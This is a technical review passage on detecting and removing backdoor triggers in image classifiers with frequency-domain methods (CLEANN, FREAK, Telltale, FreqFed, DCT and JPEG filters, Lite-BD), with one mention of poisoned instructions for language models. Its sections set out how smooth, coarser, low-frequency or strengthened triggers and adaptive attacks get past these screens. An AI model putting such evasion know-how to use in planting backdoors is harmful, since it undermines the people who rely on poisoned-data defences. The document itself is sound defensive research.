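If 1% of a training set is poisoned, a detector's false-positive rate would have to be below 1% for half of its alarms to be correct. The traffic-sign detector's false-positive rate is 12.1%, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct at that level of poisoning.

A defender who discards every flagged image would lose 1,140 clean pictures, or 2.3% of the clean data, so the false alarms may matter little. But the loss is probably uneven, because pictures with fine texture or strong camera noise are more likely to be flagged. A class with many of them would shrink more than the others. A defender who can't spare the data could have a person check the 1,620 flagged images, but this works only if the poisons are dirty-label rather than clean-label.

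The missed images matter more. At a detection rate of 96.3%, about 19 of the 500 poisoned images would remain. The trigger in the running case is a small square, so the BadNets rate of 90.5% is a better guide, and about 48 would remain at that rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports a working BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images, so the screen would probably stop this attack. The margin is not large, because an attacker who contributed 790 poisoned images instead of 500 would still have about 75 after screening at the 90.5% rate.

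The defender fares worse at inference. If one incoming picture in 10,000 carries a trigger, about 239 of every 240 alarms are false and block legitimate users. If the detector misses the trigger 9.5% of the time and its errors are independent between pictures, an attacker who submits seven pictures with the trigger also has about a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

### CLEANN: modelling clean patches

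A detector can also learn from clean images alone and flag any input that does not fit. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) does this for a defender who has bought a finished model, suspects a backdoor and wants to screen inputs as they arrive. The defender has the model's weights and some unlabelled clean images, but not the training data. One part of CLEANN examines DCT coefficients, and another examines the model's internal features.

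The DCT part cuts each picture into patches, 4 by 4 pixels for small pictures and 8 by 8 for large ones, and transforms each patch separately. The coefficients from the three colour channels form one list per patch, with 48 numbers for a small patch and 192 for a large one. Beforehand, CLEANN builds a dictionary of 1,000 such lists from clean pictures. It starts with a few random patches and adds more, favouring those the current dictionary reproduces worst, so that the dictionary also covers unusual textures.

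CLEANN approximates each patch of a new image as a weighted sum of five dictionary entries, chosen by orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the entry that best matches the patch, subtracts its weighted contribution, and then picks the best match for the remainder, refitting all the weights at each step. Five entries are usually enough to reconstruct a clean patch with little error, while a patch that contains part of a trigger should leave a larger error.

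The cut-off for "larger" comes from a multivariate version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. Let e be the error for a patch, a list of d numbers, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the errors on clean patches. With a large clean sample,

$$D(e)=(e-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)^{\top},\qquad P\big(D(e)\ge\epsilon^2\big)\le\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}$$

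The inequality does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. A picture has K² patches, and one outlying patch is enough to flag it, so Javaheripi and colleagues obtain

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{K^2}$$

A 32-by-32 picture has 64 patches, so guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% for the whole picture requires a rate of at most about 0.08% per patch. A 224-by-224 picture has 784 patches, which lowers the per-patch limit to 0.0065%. The paper lists ε² as 5 × 10⁻⁴ for most of its tests, but Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee nothing with a value that small. The number makes sense if it is the ratio d/ε². The false-positive rate would then be at most 3% for traffic signs and 32% for faces. Actual rates should be lower, because Chebyshev's inequality usually gives a loose bound.

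CLEANN then tries to repair the picture before it reaches the model. It marks the outlying patches and removes isolated marks, which are often false alarms. It then restores the outline of the larger marked areas and blanks out those areas. In the running example, removing isolated marks could leave the 3-by-3 corner square in the picture, since the square fits inside a single 4-by-4 patch and might produce only one mark.

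The second part rebuilds the features in the model's penultimate layer from those of clean images and passes the result to the rest of the network. This often removes the trigger's influence, so the model classifies the image correctly.

Javaheripi and colleagues tested the two parts together on five combinations of dataset and trigger:

| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Triggered images classified correctly |
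|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4-by-4 square | 100% | 0% | 0.1 | 98.7% |
| Traffic signs, 4-by-4 square | 99.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 94.7% |
| Traffic signs, 6-by-6 Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.4 | 83.5% |
| Faces, 59-by-59 computed square | 93.5% | 0% | 0.8 | 70.1% |
| Faces, computed watermark | 58.6% | 0% | 2.0 | 41.4% |

In the watermark test, the attack never succeeded after the defence, but the model still misclassified most of the triggered faces, partly because the watermark covers so much of the picture. Preparation took about 11 seconds for the traffic signs and 51 for the faces.

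These results are for both parts combined, so it is unclear how much the DCT contributes. Javaheripi and colleagues expect frequency analysis to work best on digital triggers and warn that physical ones, such as a sticky note, might evade it. They also calculate the chance that a trigger escapes both parts by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent. But both parts process the same picture, so a trigger too faint for one may well be too faint for the other.

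For faces, the DCT part also used a different cut-off for each trigger, 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the square and 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the watermark. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose between them.

Unlike a test for excess high-frequency energy, CLEANN can flag any unusual combination of coefficients, including low-frequency ones. It is still likely to miss a smooth pattern spread across the whole image, as are other methods that examine each block separately.

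### What each method needs

For comparison, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned images without using frequencies. It trains a classifier on the suspect data, then rebuilds each image's internal features as a mixture of features from clean images with the same label. Finally, it looks for a leftover difference that many images in the class share. Averaged over the attacks on each of three datasets, SCR caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images with a false-positive rate below 2%. Most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 1% or 5%.

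| | Zeng and colleagues | Javaheripi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | about 11,000 to 50,000 | 430 to 2,622 | 30 per class (300 for CIFAR-10) |
| Class labels on them | no | no | yes |
| Access to a model | none | weights of the finished model | a model trained on the suspect data |
| Where it works | training set or inference | inference | training set |
| Result | flags images | flags and repairs images | flags images |

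The main drawback of the 2021 detector is the large clean set used to train it. Zeng and colleagues used the entire original training set of each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 clean images. A defender with that many trustworthy, labelled images for the same task could train the final model on them and ignore the suspect data. The detector is more useful when clean images are plentiful but unlabelled, or when the defender wants to screen inputs to someone else's model.

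Using the suspect data as the "clean" set would avoid the need for separate clean images, but could cause the detector to miss the trigger. In the running example, each of the 500 poisoned images would appear once among the originals and once among the altered copies. The trigger would then be equally common in both groups, so it would not help the network tell them apart. CLEANN has a similar weakness. Its dictionary favours patches that are hard to reproduce, so a triggered patch in the clean sample is especially likely to become an entry, and CLEANN could then reproduce the trigger almost perfectly.

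SCR needs a trained model, so the defender must train on poisoned data before cleaning it. The method also assumes a single target class, because it looks for classes that stand out from the rest. If 1% of the images were poisoned and the false-positive rate were 2%, only a third of the images it flagged would actually be poisoned. But when Yang and colleagues discarded the flagged images and retrained, the average ASR fell below 1%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal would give. False alarms at about this rate can therefore be acceptable when the defender is cleaning a training set.

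### The 2021 detector in recent work

Detectors that use the DCT still appear, but some of the newest apply it to model updates or gradients instead of images. *ZORRO* (2025) uses low-frequency DCT coefficients of model updates to find poisoning when several parties train a network together. *ProtegoFed* (2026) transforms the gradient from each training example to filter out poisoned instructions for language models.

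Current comparisons seem to rarely include the 2021 detector. Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, none of which examines image frequencies, even though one of their twelve attacks hides its trigger in DCT coefficients. *3S-Attack* (2025) tested the 2021 detector and reports that it could not reliably separate that attack's poisoned images from clean ones. The result comes from researchers promoting an attack designed to leave little trace in the spectrum, so it is weak evidence of how the detector handles ordinary triggers. Zeng and colleagues had already found that their detector needed retraining to cope with smooth triggers.

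In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the model's features and its weights. WaNet and an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours changed the images very little but could still leave clear traces inside the model, which suggests that screening only the images can miss some attacks. Clean-label attacks tended to do the opposite, with large changes to the images and small ones to the weights. The study measured image changes by pixel differences and visual similarity, not frequency spectra, so a DCT detector might still detect changes that were small by these measures.

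Tajalli and colleagues also found that some attacks use a weaker trigger in the training images than at inference. Zeng and colleagues propose their detector for both training and inference, but report only one detection rate per trigger. For such an attack, a rate measured on the stronger trigger would overstate how many poisoned training images the detector can find.

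## Detecting poison from the frequency behaviour of the model

A detector that examines only the picture can miss a trigger whose spectrum looks ordinary. But every working trigger has to change the model's output, and that change may be harder to hide. Some detectors therefore apply frequency analysis to the model. One measures which of a picture's frequencies affect the output most. Others transform the record of how well the model fits each training image, or the model's weights, so "frequency" in those methods does not refer to the picture.

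### Fourier sensitivity maps

A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. A Fourier sensitivity map shows how much that top score would change if one of the picture's waves became slightly stronger while its phase stayed the same. If z is the top score and |F(u,v)| the magnitude of a DFT coefficient, the map is

$$S(u,v)=\frac{\partial z}{\partial |F(u,v)|}$$

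The chain rule gives a more informative form. Let G be the DFT of the pixel gradient, the grid of numbers that says how the score responds to each pixel. Then, up to a factor of two for the mirrored pairs of waves in a real image,

$$S(u,v)=|G(u,v)|\cos\big(\varphi_F(u,v)-\varphi_G(u,v)\big)$$

The map is high where the score responds strongly to a frequency and the crests of the picture's wave line up with that response. The formula doesn't include the wave's strength, so a faint trigger can change the map a great deal while barely changing the picture's spectrum. It can do this by switching the network to a different response, which changes G. The map describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't predict what would happen if a wave were removed completely.

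### FREAK

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, found that the most sensitive frequencies of a backdoored model differ sharply between clean and triggered pictures. Their detector, FREAK, checks each input to a finished model for this difference:

1. Compute the map for 32 clean images. In each map, mark the 5,000 frequencies with the highest values, about a tenth of those in a 224-by-224 picture. Average the marked maps to get a reference.
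2. Mark the maps of another 128 clean images in the same way. Add up the marks within 12-by-12 squares and measure how far each result is from the reference. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
3. Fit a Gaussian curve to the 128 distances. Compute the log-likelihood of each distance, which says how well it fits the curve, and record the mean and standard deviation of these values.
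4. For a new image, compute the distance and its log-likelihood. Flag the image if the log-likelihood is more than α standard deviations from the recorded mean. The default α is 1.

The procedure needs no labels and just 160 clean images, far fewer than the 11,000 or more that Zeng and colleagues used for their DCT detector.

Steps 3 and 4 flag images that are unusually far from the reference or unusually close to it. If the distances followed a Gaussian distribution, the default setting would flag about 12% of clean images. The measured rates are between 1.4% and 5.3%, so the Gaussian is probably a poor fit, and a defender would do better to choose α by counting false alarms on clean images. A sample of 128 gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, since each false alarm adds 0.8 percentage points.

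Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean pictures for each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | changes to middle and high frequencies | 100% | 1.4% |
| CYO | changes to frequencies that strongly affect the model | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | small square | 96.6% | 2.7% |
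| FIBA | low frequencies blended in from another picture | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| SIG | regular stripes | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend | faint overlay of another picture | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The FIBA result is the most relevant to premise 4, which says that an attacker cannot move the trigger to other frequencies and keep it effective. FIBA puts its trigger at low frequencies, where a test for excess high-frequency energy would miss it, but FREAK still catches nine in ten of these pictures. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the lower rate to overlap with the low frequencies that a clean network also relies on. Overlap could also explain the failure on Blend, since the overlaid picture has much the same spectrum as the one beneath it.

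FREAK flags WaNet's warped pictures hardly more often than clean ones, which is puzzling because Rao and colleagues found that networks learn the WaNet backdoor from middle and high frequencies. Perhaps the warp affects different frequencies in each picture. Or the backdoor may have been weak, so that the model barely reacted to it and there was little to detect. The FREAK paper gives a success rate (above 95%) only for the three attacks that work directly on frequencies: FTrojan, CYO and FIBA.

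The paper also gives the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. Both are well above the 1% in the running case. A lower rate might not hurt FREAK if the backdoor still works, because FREAK examines one input at a time.

### How much the settings matter

Detection of FTrojan and CYO stays above 96% in every setting that Hammoud and colleagues tried, and larger clean sets improve it little. A deeper network gives similar detection rates but more false alarms, up to 7.3% for FIBA.

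Detection and false positives are harder to balance for FIBA, the low-frequency attack. Raising α from 1 to 4 lowers the false-positive rate from 5.3% to 1.3%, but detection falls from 90% to 65%. Using smaller squares in step 2 raises detection to 92% and the false-positive rate to 9%.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that marking more frequencies reduces both false positives and detection. That is true when comparing 7,500 marked frequencies with 2,500, but the default of 5,000 has a lower false-positive rate than either for all three attacks. The default may have been a lucky choice, or they may have picked it after seeing these results. Either way, the rates in the table are probably slightly optimistic for a new attack.

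### Telltale

FREAK checks inputs to a trained model. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead screens a training set, using the history of each example during training. It is meant for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it on.

The training loss measures how badly the model's output fits an example's label. A poisoned example trains the model on a different task from the clean ones, so its loss should change differently from one epoch to the next, but no simple rule separates the two. In pilot experiments on CIFAR-10, images poisoned with an ordinary backdoor had a lower loss than clean ones, while those poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, had a higher loss. The losses for partial backdoors, which work only on images from one chosen class, overlapped with those of clean images.

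Telltale, the resulting detector, has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and record the loss of every example at each epoch.
2. When the loss on a validation set levels off, train for a fixed number of further epochs and keep only the losses from this late period. In the BadNets test, this meant epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress each example's record with an LSTM encoder, a small network for sequences.
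4. Apply a fast Fourier transform, a quick way to compute the DFT, and keep both magnitudes and phases.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated points out. Remove the examples that fall outside the clean group.

DBSCAN does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, which matters because most datasets contain no poison. When Gao and colleagues instead used k-means to split the data into two groups, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

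| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended cartoon | 1% | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| ISSBA, a faint trigger that differs between images | 1% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| No attack | 0% | none to detect | 1.24% |

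At its BadNets rates, Telltale would catch about 499 of the 500 poisoned images in the running case and flag about 84 clean ones. About 86% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with about 30% for the 2021 DCT detector. Narcissus is harder because it poisons only 25 images, or 0.05%. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 300 clean images.

Telltale missed 67 poisoned images in a test on WaNet, but the trained model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class, so those 40 had probably contributed little to the backdoor. Telltale also flagged 104 clean images in the same test. The model misclassified 61 of these, which suggests that the method tends to discard difficult or wrongly labelled examples.

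According to the abstract, the false-positive rate was at most 0.61% in all evaluations, but it was 1.24% on the clean dataset. That is about 620 false alarms, which might lead a data company to accuse honest contributors. ASSET and CT, two earlier detectors that also need a trusted clean set, did worse on the same data, with rates of about 37% and 6.6%.

### How much the Fourier transform adds

Telltale applies its transform to the encoder's output rather than directly to the losses, so a high frequency there need not correspond to a loss that jumps up and down from epoch to epoch. Saying that poisoned images have a characteristic rhythm of learning therefore describes the method only loosely.

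When Gao and colleagues left out the transform, detection fell from 99.9% to 83.3% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.17% to 40.1%. Leaving out the encoder instead had almost as large an effect. However, DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which points are close, and the transform changes the scale of the data, so the comparison is fair only if the radius suited both versions. The paper mentions a single value for all experiments.

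Restricting the record to late epochs also helps, but less. With the record from all epochs, Telltale detected 90.2% of the BadNets images and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones.

### Access, computation and adaptive attacks

FREAK needs the gradients of the model it protects. A customer who can only send pictures to a commercial service and read the answers cannot compute a sensitivity map. With access to the weights, each check takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, or roughly three times the work of an ordinary prediction. FREAK also leaves the backdoor in the model, so the defender has to keep checking inputs for as long as the model is in use. (Hammoud and colleagues also tried erasing and rebuilding the sensitive frequencies, which is a form of purification.)

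Telltale needs no trusted clean images, since the validation set can presumably come from the suspect data. Its main drawback is that the defender must complete a training run on that data, then discard the poisoned model and train again, which roughly doubles the computation. Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used 120 epochs, and Narcissus needed 400. The method still worked with a late period of only 14 epochs when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an existing ImageNet model, but it would have no usable record from a model that sees each example only once or twice.

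Neither method was tested in its own paper against an attack designed to defeat it. CYO targets sensitive frequencies, but its trigger is not designed to make the map of a poisoned picture resemble that of a clean one. FREAK most needs to be tested against an attack designed to do this.

Gao and colleagues test an adaptive attack with 0.3% of the images poisoned. Telltale caught 95.3% of the poisoned images, with a false-positive rate of 1.97%. However, the attack targets a different kind of defence. It makes clean and poisoned images look alike in the model's internal features but doesn't deliberately change their losses. The pilot experiments suggest that an attacker could influence the losses too, since the choice of trigger and backdoor moved the losses of poisoned images from below those of clean images to above them. The paper doesn't test whether an attacker without control of the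 training could match the loss record of clean images closely enough to fool the clustering.

### Frequencies in a model's weights

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the weights to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the images, so it cannot screen them. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) screens the weights instead.

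In FreqFed, the server applies a two-dimensional DCT to each participant's weights and keeps the low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total for a square grid. It then measures the angle between every pair of participants' coefficient lists and groups similar participants with a variant of DBSCAN. The server averages only the weights from the largest group. This lets FreqFed reject a participant's contribution, but it cannot identify a poisoned image.

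FreqFed cut the success rate of a pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0% when 30% of participants were malicious. Clean accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.1% without an attack. The method assumes that fewer than half the participants are malicious, because otherwise the poisoned group may be the largest.

Low frequencies are less meaningful for weights than for pixels because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene, while the order of the neurons in a layer is largely arbitrary. Reordering the neurons, with matching changes in the next layer, changes the DCT of the weights but not the network's behaviour. FreqFed can still compare participants' models because all participants start each round from the same model, with the neurons in the same order.

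A related objection in *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) is that FreqFed offers no significant improvement over FLAME, an earlier defence that groups the original numbers instead of their DCT coefficients. An orthonormal DCT preserves distances and angles, so grouping either should give the same result. This would follow if FreqFed kept every coefficient, but it keeps only an eighth, so the choice of coefficients could still help.

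In the comparison by Fereidooni and colleagues, FreqFed's advantage over FLAME appears mainly in attacks that have no trigger. Against a backdoor attack, each defence reduced the success rate to 0% on all three datasets, and their clean accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. When participants scrambled labels to damage the model, FreqFed kept 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while FLAME kept 65.4%.

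FreqFed's adaptive tests are more direct than those of FREAK or Telltale. In one, malicious participants trained their models to match the low-frequency coefficients of an honest model, and FreqFed still reduced the backdoor's success to 0%. The published results cover only one balance between matching the coefficients and learning the backdoor, so they don't show what a more cautious attacker could achieve. In another test, the attackers repeatedly replaced their low-frequency coefficients with honest ones. That backdoor failed even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence about detection.

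### Later methods for shared training

Huang and Yang also tested FreqFed in a simulation with 200 participants, 40 of them malicious. It did better than most alternatives, but the backdoor's success jumped whenever the server chose a group with many attackers. Each round used ten randomly chosen participants, so in about 3% of rounds at least five would be malicious by chance. Over 100 rounds, FreqFed's assumption of an honest majority would fail about three times.

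Huang and Yang's method, TASER, is meant for swarms of drones that train a model without a central server. Each drone applies the DCT to its gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights. It scores every frequency by how strongly and consistently that frequency contributes to learning from the drone's own clean data. It then requests only the highest-scoring coefficients from its neighbours, without trying to identify attackers. Keeping 10% of the coefficients lowered a stealthy backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 to about 15%, with a loss of up to 5% in accuracy. Huang and Yang report that stealthy attacks concentrate their energy in the middle frequencies, whereas FreqFed looks for differences in the low ones. An attacker who knew the scoring rule could try to place the backdoor in the highest-scoring frequencies, but Huang and Yang did not test this.

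*ZORRO* defends split learning, in which participants take turns training the first and last layers of a network while a server holds the rest. Each participant checks several recent versions of these layers for unusual frequencies and removes the most suspicious one before passing on the others. A malicious participant might skip the check, so each must supply a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, without revealing its weights. The reported attack success rate is below 6%, and the procedure adds less than ten seconds for layers with a million weights.

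## Removing triggers with DCT filters, DFT filters and JPEG

A defender can filter every picture to remove triggers, without deciding which ones are poisoned. This avoids false alarms, but every clean picture loses some detail.

### Transform, mask, invert

To filter a picture by frequency, the defender transforms it, multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, and transforms the result back. If T is the transform, f the picture and M the grid of multipliers, called the mask, the filtered picture is

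$$\hat f=T^{-1}\big(M\odot Tf\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A low-pass mask has zeros at high frequencies, a high-pass mask at low ones, and a band-stop mask in one range only. With the orthonormal DCT, the damage to a clean picture is easy to calculate, because the transform conserves energy:

$$\sum_{x,y}\big(f-\hat f\big)^2=\sum_{u,v}\big(1-M(u,v)\big)^2\,C(u,v)^2$$

The operation is linear, so it treats the trigger's change in the same way as the picture and can separate the two only where their spectra differ. In the earlier row of eight pixels, deleting the upper four DCT indices removes 0.1% of the gentle ramp's variation and 57% of the ten-level spike's energy. The spike becomes a bump about four levels high, which spreads into the neighbouring pixels and might still activate a backdoor. The same filter would remove 92% of the variation in the striped shirt and leave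 it almost plain grey.

JPEG is nonlinear because its rounding erases small coefficients but keeps large ones. A strong trigger can therefore survive JPEG compression that would erase a weak one.

### Filtering the training set or the inputs

A filter applied before training can stop the backdoor from forming, because the network is trained only on what is left of the trigger. The network also adapts to filtered images, which limits the loss of clean accuracy.

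Filtering the inputs to a trained model is harder. The backdoor already exists, and an attacker who controls the input picture can strengthen the trigger to compensate. The model was also trained on sharp pictures and may misclassify smoother ones. When Hammoud and colleagues, who developed FREAK, applied a 3-by-3 Gaussian blur to the inputs of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 65%.

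In *Checkerboard*, a blur of the same size lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.5 points. The paper doesn't explain why, but the models were probably trained on blurred images as well. If so, its results show the combined effect of filtering at training and test time, which favours the defender more than filtering test inputs alone.

### Cutting off the highest DCT coefficients

*Checkerboard* describes a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint chequered pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 10 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the set) gave an attack success rate of 95.7%. On ImageNet-100, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, 520 poisoned images and a change of 16 levels gave a success rate of 83.8%. The attacker can also use a stronger trigger at inference than in training.

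The DCT defence transforms the whole image and deletes a square block of coefficients from the corner where both indices are highest. The next table shows the results for increasing block sizes.

| Side of deleted corner | Energy of pattern removed | CIFAR-10 ASR, training strength | CIFAR-10 ASR, doubled | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | ImageNet-100 ASR, training strength | ImageNet-100 ASR, 1.5 times | ImageNet-100 clean accuracy |
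|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 95.7% | 99.99% | 94.6% | 83.8% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 66% | 47.6% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 50.3% | 86.3% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 81% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 94.7% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 69.6% |
| 8 | 91% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 68.9% |
| 12 | 94% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 96% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 68.1% |

The second column follows from the DCT formula. In a row that alternates from pixel to pixel, the share of the energy at index N − j is close to

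$$\frac{8}{\pi^2 j^2}\quad\text{for odd } j,\qquad 0\quad\text{for even } j$$

so the highest index holds 81%, the third highest 9%, and so on. For a picture, the share inside the corner is the square of the share along one row. The column gives the values for 32-pixel pictures, and those for 224-pixel pictures are within about one point.

The sharp drop in attack success between a 2-by-2 and a 4-by-4 corner probably depends more on where the remaining pattern lies than on its energy. After the larger cut, a doubled trigger still has about 75% of the original pattern's energy, yet it succeeds less than 4% of the time. The highest DCT pattern is a chequerboard that is strongest in the middle of the picture and fades towards the borders. Deleting it removes too much from the middle, leaving a chequerboard there with about 62% of the original strength and with light and dark swapped. A one-pixel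 shift also swaps light and dark, and training usually includes small random shifts, so the network may well respond to both versions. The 4-by-4 cut leaves the middle much closer to clean, and the remaining pattern is strongest along the borders.

CIFAR-10 models lose little accuracy with the filter. Under an exact 1/f² law, the 4-by-4 block holds about 0.1% of the variation in a 32-by-32-pixel image, and the 16-by-16 block holds about 3%. The loss of up to 1.9 points on ImageNet-100 is more surprising, because the 16-by-16 block is only 0.5% of the coefficients there. Some of that loss may be random variation between training runs.

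### A coarser pattern gets through

The attack works again when its squares are two pixels wide instead of one. By the DCT formula, most of the coarser pattern's energy lies near the middle index in each direction. On CIFAR-10, filtering out even the 12-by-12 corner removes less than 0.1% of the pattern's energy, and filtering out the 16-by-16 corner removes about 17%.

With this pattern and 100 poisoned images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 25% and 52% across the five corner sizes, and between 88% and 98% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength at inference. On ImageNet-100, with 650 poisoned images, the ASR was 31% to 46% at training strength and 82% to 88% at 1.5 times that strength. Part of the recovery comes from the larger number of poisoned images. With only 20 poisoned images and no filter, the coarser pattern succeeded 33.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.7%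 for the fine one. A lower-frequency trigger therefore requires more poisoned images, although 100 is still only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

The results for the coarser pattern also vary more than the filters can explain. Neither a 2-by-2 nor a 4-by-4 corner cut removes a noticeable part of this pattern, yet the CIFAR-10 ASR at training strength was 37% with the 2-by-2 cut and 52% with the 4-by-4 cut. Differences of 10 to 15 points in these tests may therefore be due to chance.

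A defender could respond with a stronger filter. In a 32-pixel picture, keeping only the 10-by-10 block of lowest-frequency coefficients would leave about 0.3% of the coarser pattern's energy, but under the 1/f² law it would also remove about a quarter of the picture's own variation.

### JPEG and a single-wave filter against the same attack

Lower JPEG quality settings mean stronger compression. At qualities of 50, 75 and 85, the ASR of the fine pattern stayed below 1% on both datasets, even with a stronger trigger. At quality 95, it was 44.8% on CIFAR-10 and rose to 89.2% when the trigger's strength was doubled. JPEG lowered clean accuracy more than the DCT corner filter did. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.4% at quality 85 and 89.7% at quality 50.

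The coarser pattern also did better against JPEG. On CIFAR-10 at quality 75, it succeeded 23.9% of the time at training strength and 94.6% of the time at twice that strength. At quality 50, these rates fell to 3.1% and 52.7%.

JPEG's near-zero rates against the fine pattern are hard to explain from the encoder's arithmetic. In an 8-by-8 block, a chequered pattern of 10 levels contributes about 66 to the highest-frequency brightness coefficient. At quality 50, common encoders use the JPEG standard's example table, where the entry for that coefficient is 99, so 66 would round up to 99 instead of down to zero. At quality 85, the entry is about 30, and 66 would become 60. Much of the pattern should therefore survive in the middle of each block. The tests may have used different encoder settings, or the network may respond only to a pattern that is even across the whole picture.

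*Checkerboard* also tests a filter made for this one trigger. It measures how strongly the picture matches the chequered pattern and subtracts that amount:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)\,Q(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)^2},\qquad \hat f=f-cQ,\qquad Q(x,y)=(-1)^{x+y}$$

For images with an even number of pixels per side, Q is a single wave in the DFT, so this is a band-stop filter that deletes one coefficient. The attack still succeeded on 50% of triggered CIFAR-10 inputs and 53% of triggered ImageNet-100 inputs. With a doubled trigger, it succeeded on 89% and 85%.

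These rates are also puzzling, because the filter is linear, so a clean picture and its triggered copy should come out identical unless clipping occurs, however strong the trigger is. Clipping makes the pattern uneven, because the software cannot add all of it in areas that are almost white or black, and subtracting an even pattern then leaves a remainder. Removing a DCT corner takes out much of this remainder, because the corner includes frequencies just below the highest, which represent chequerboards whose strength varies slowly across the picture. Clipping could explain why the less specific filter worked better, although 50% seems a lot for clipping alone.

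### Trying one frequency band at a time

A defender usually doesn't know where the trigger's energy lies. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, search for it by watching how the model's answer changes. Their defence is for a customer who can only send pictures to an online model and read the labels it returns:

1. Ask the model for the picture's label.
2. Shrink the picture by a random factor and enlarge it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. Ask for the label again. If it has changed, assume that resizing destroyed a trigger and accept the new label.
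3. If the label is the same, take the DFT of the resized picture and divide it into rings of equal width around the zero frequency. Delete one ring at a time and ask for a label each time. If a label changes, accept that version. If several change, choose the version without the highest-frequency ring, because it loses the least content, and sharpen its edges.
4. If the label never changes, treat the picture as clean and use the original.

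Miah and Bi tested the two filtering stages separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The table shows the ASR after each.

| Attack | No defence | Resizing only | Band filters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 6-by-6 patch | 100% | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 100% | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| Regular stripes (SIG) | 99.9% | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
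| Smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues | 99.7% | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

The band filters fail against the patch because its energy is spread over many frequencies, and deleting one ring of frequencies removes only a fraction of it. Regular stripes are almost a single wave, so one ring can contain nearly all of their energy. Resizing the image first made the defence against stripes worse, perhaps because the super-resolution network sharpens their edges, which spreads their energy over several rings.

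Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the full defence reduced the average ASR from 99.9% to 7.2%, and the models classified 82.1% of triggered pictures correctly. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2%. Clean accuracy fell further on other datasets, from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and from 93.3% to 82.6% on traffic signs. The BadNets patch still succeeded on 54.4% of the traffic signs.

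The decision rule itself lowers clean accuracy because it treats any change of label as evidence of a trigger. Each extra ring therefore gives a clean picture another chance to end up with the wrong label. If each altered version had an independent 1% chance of changing the label, a defence with ten rings and the resizing step would change the labels of about 10% of clean pictures.

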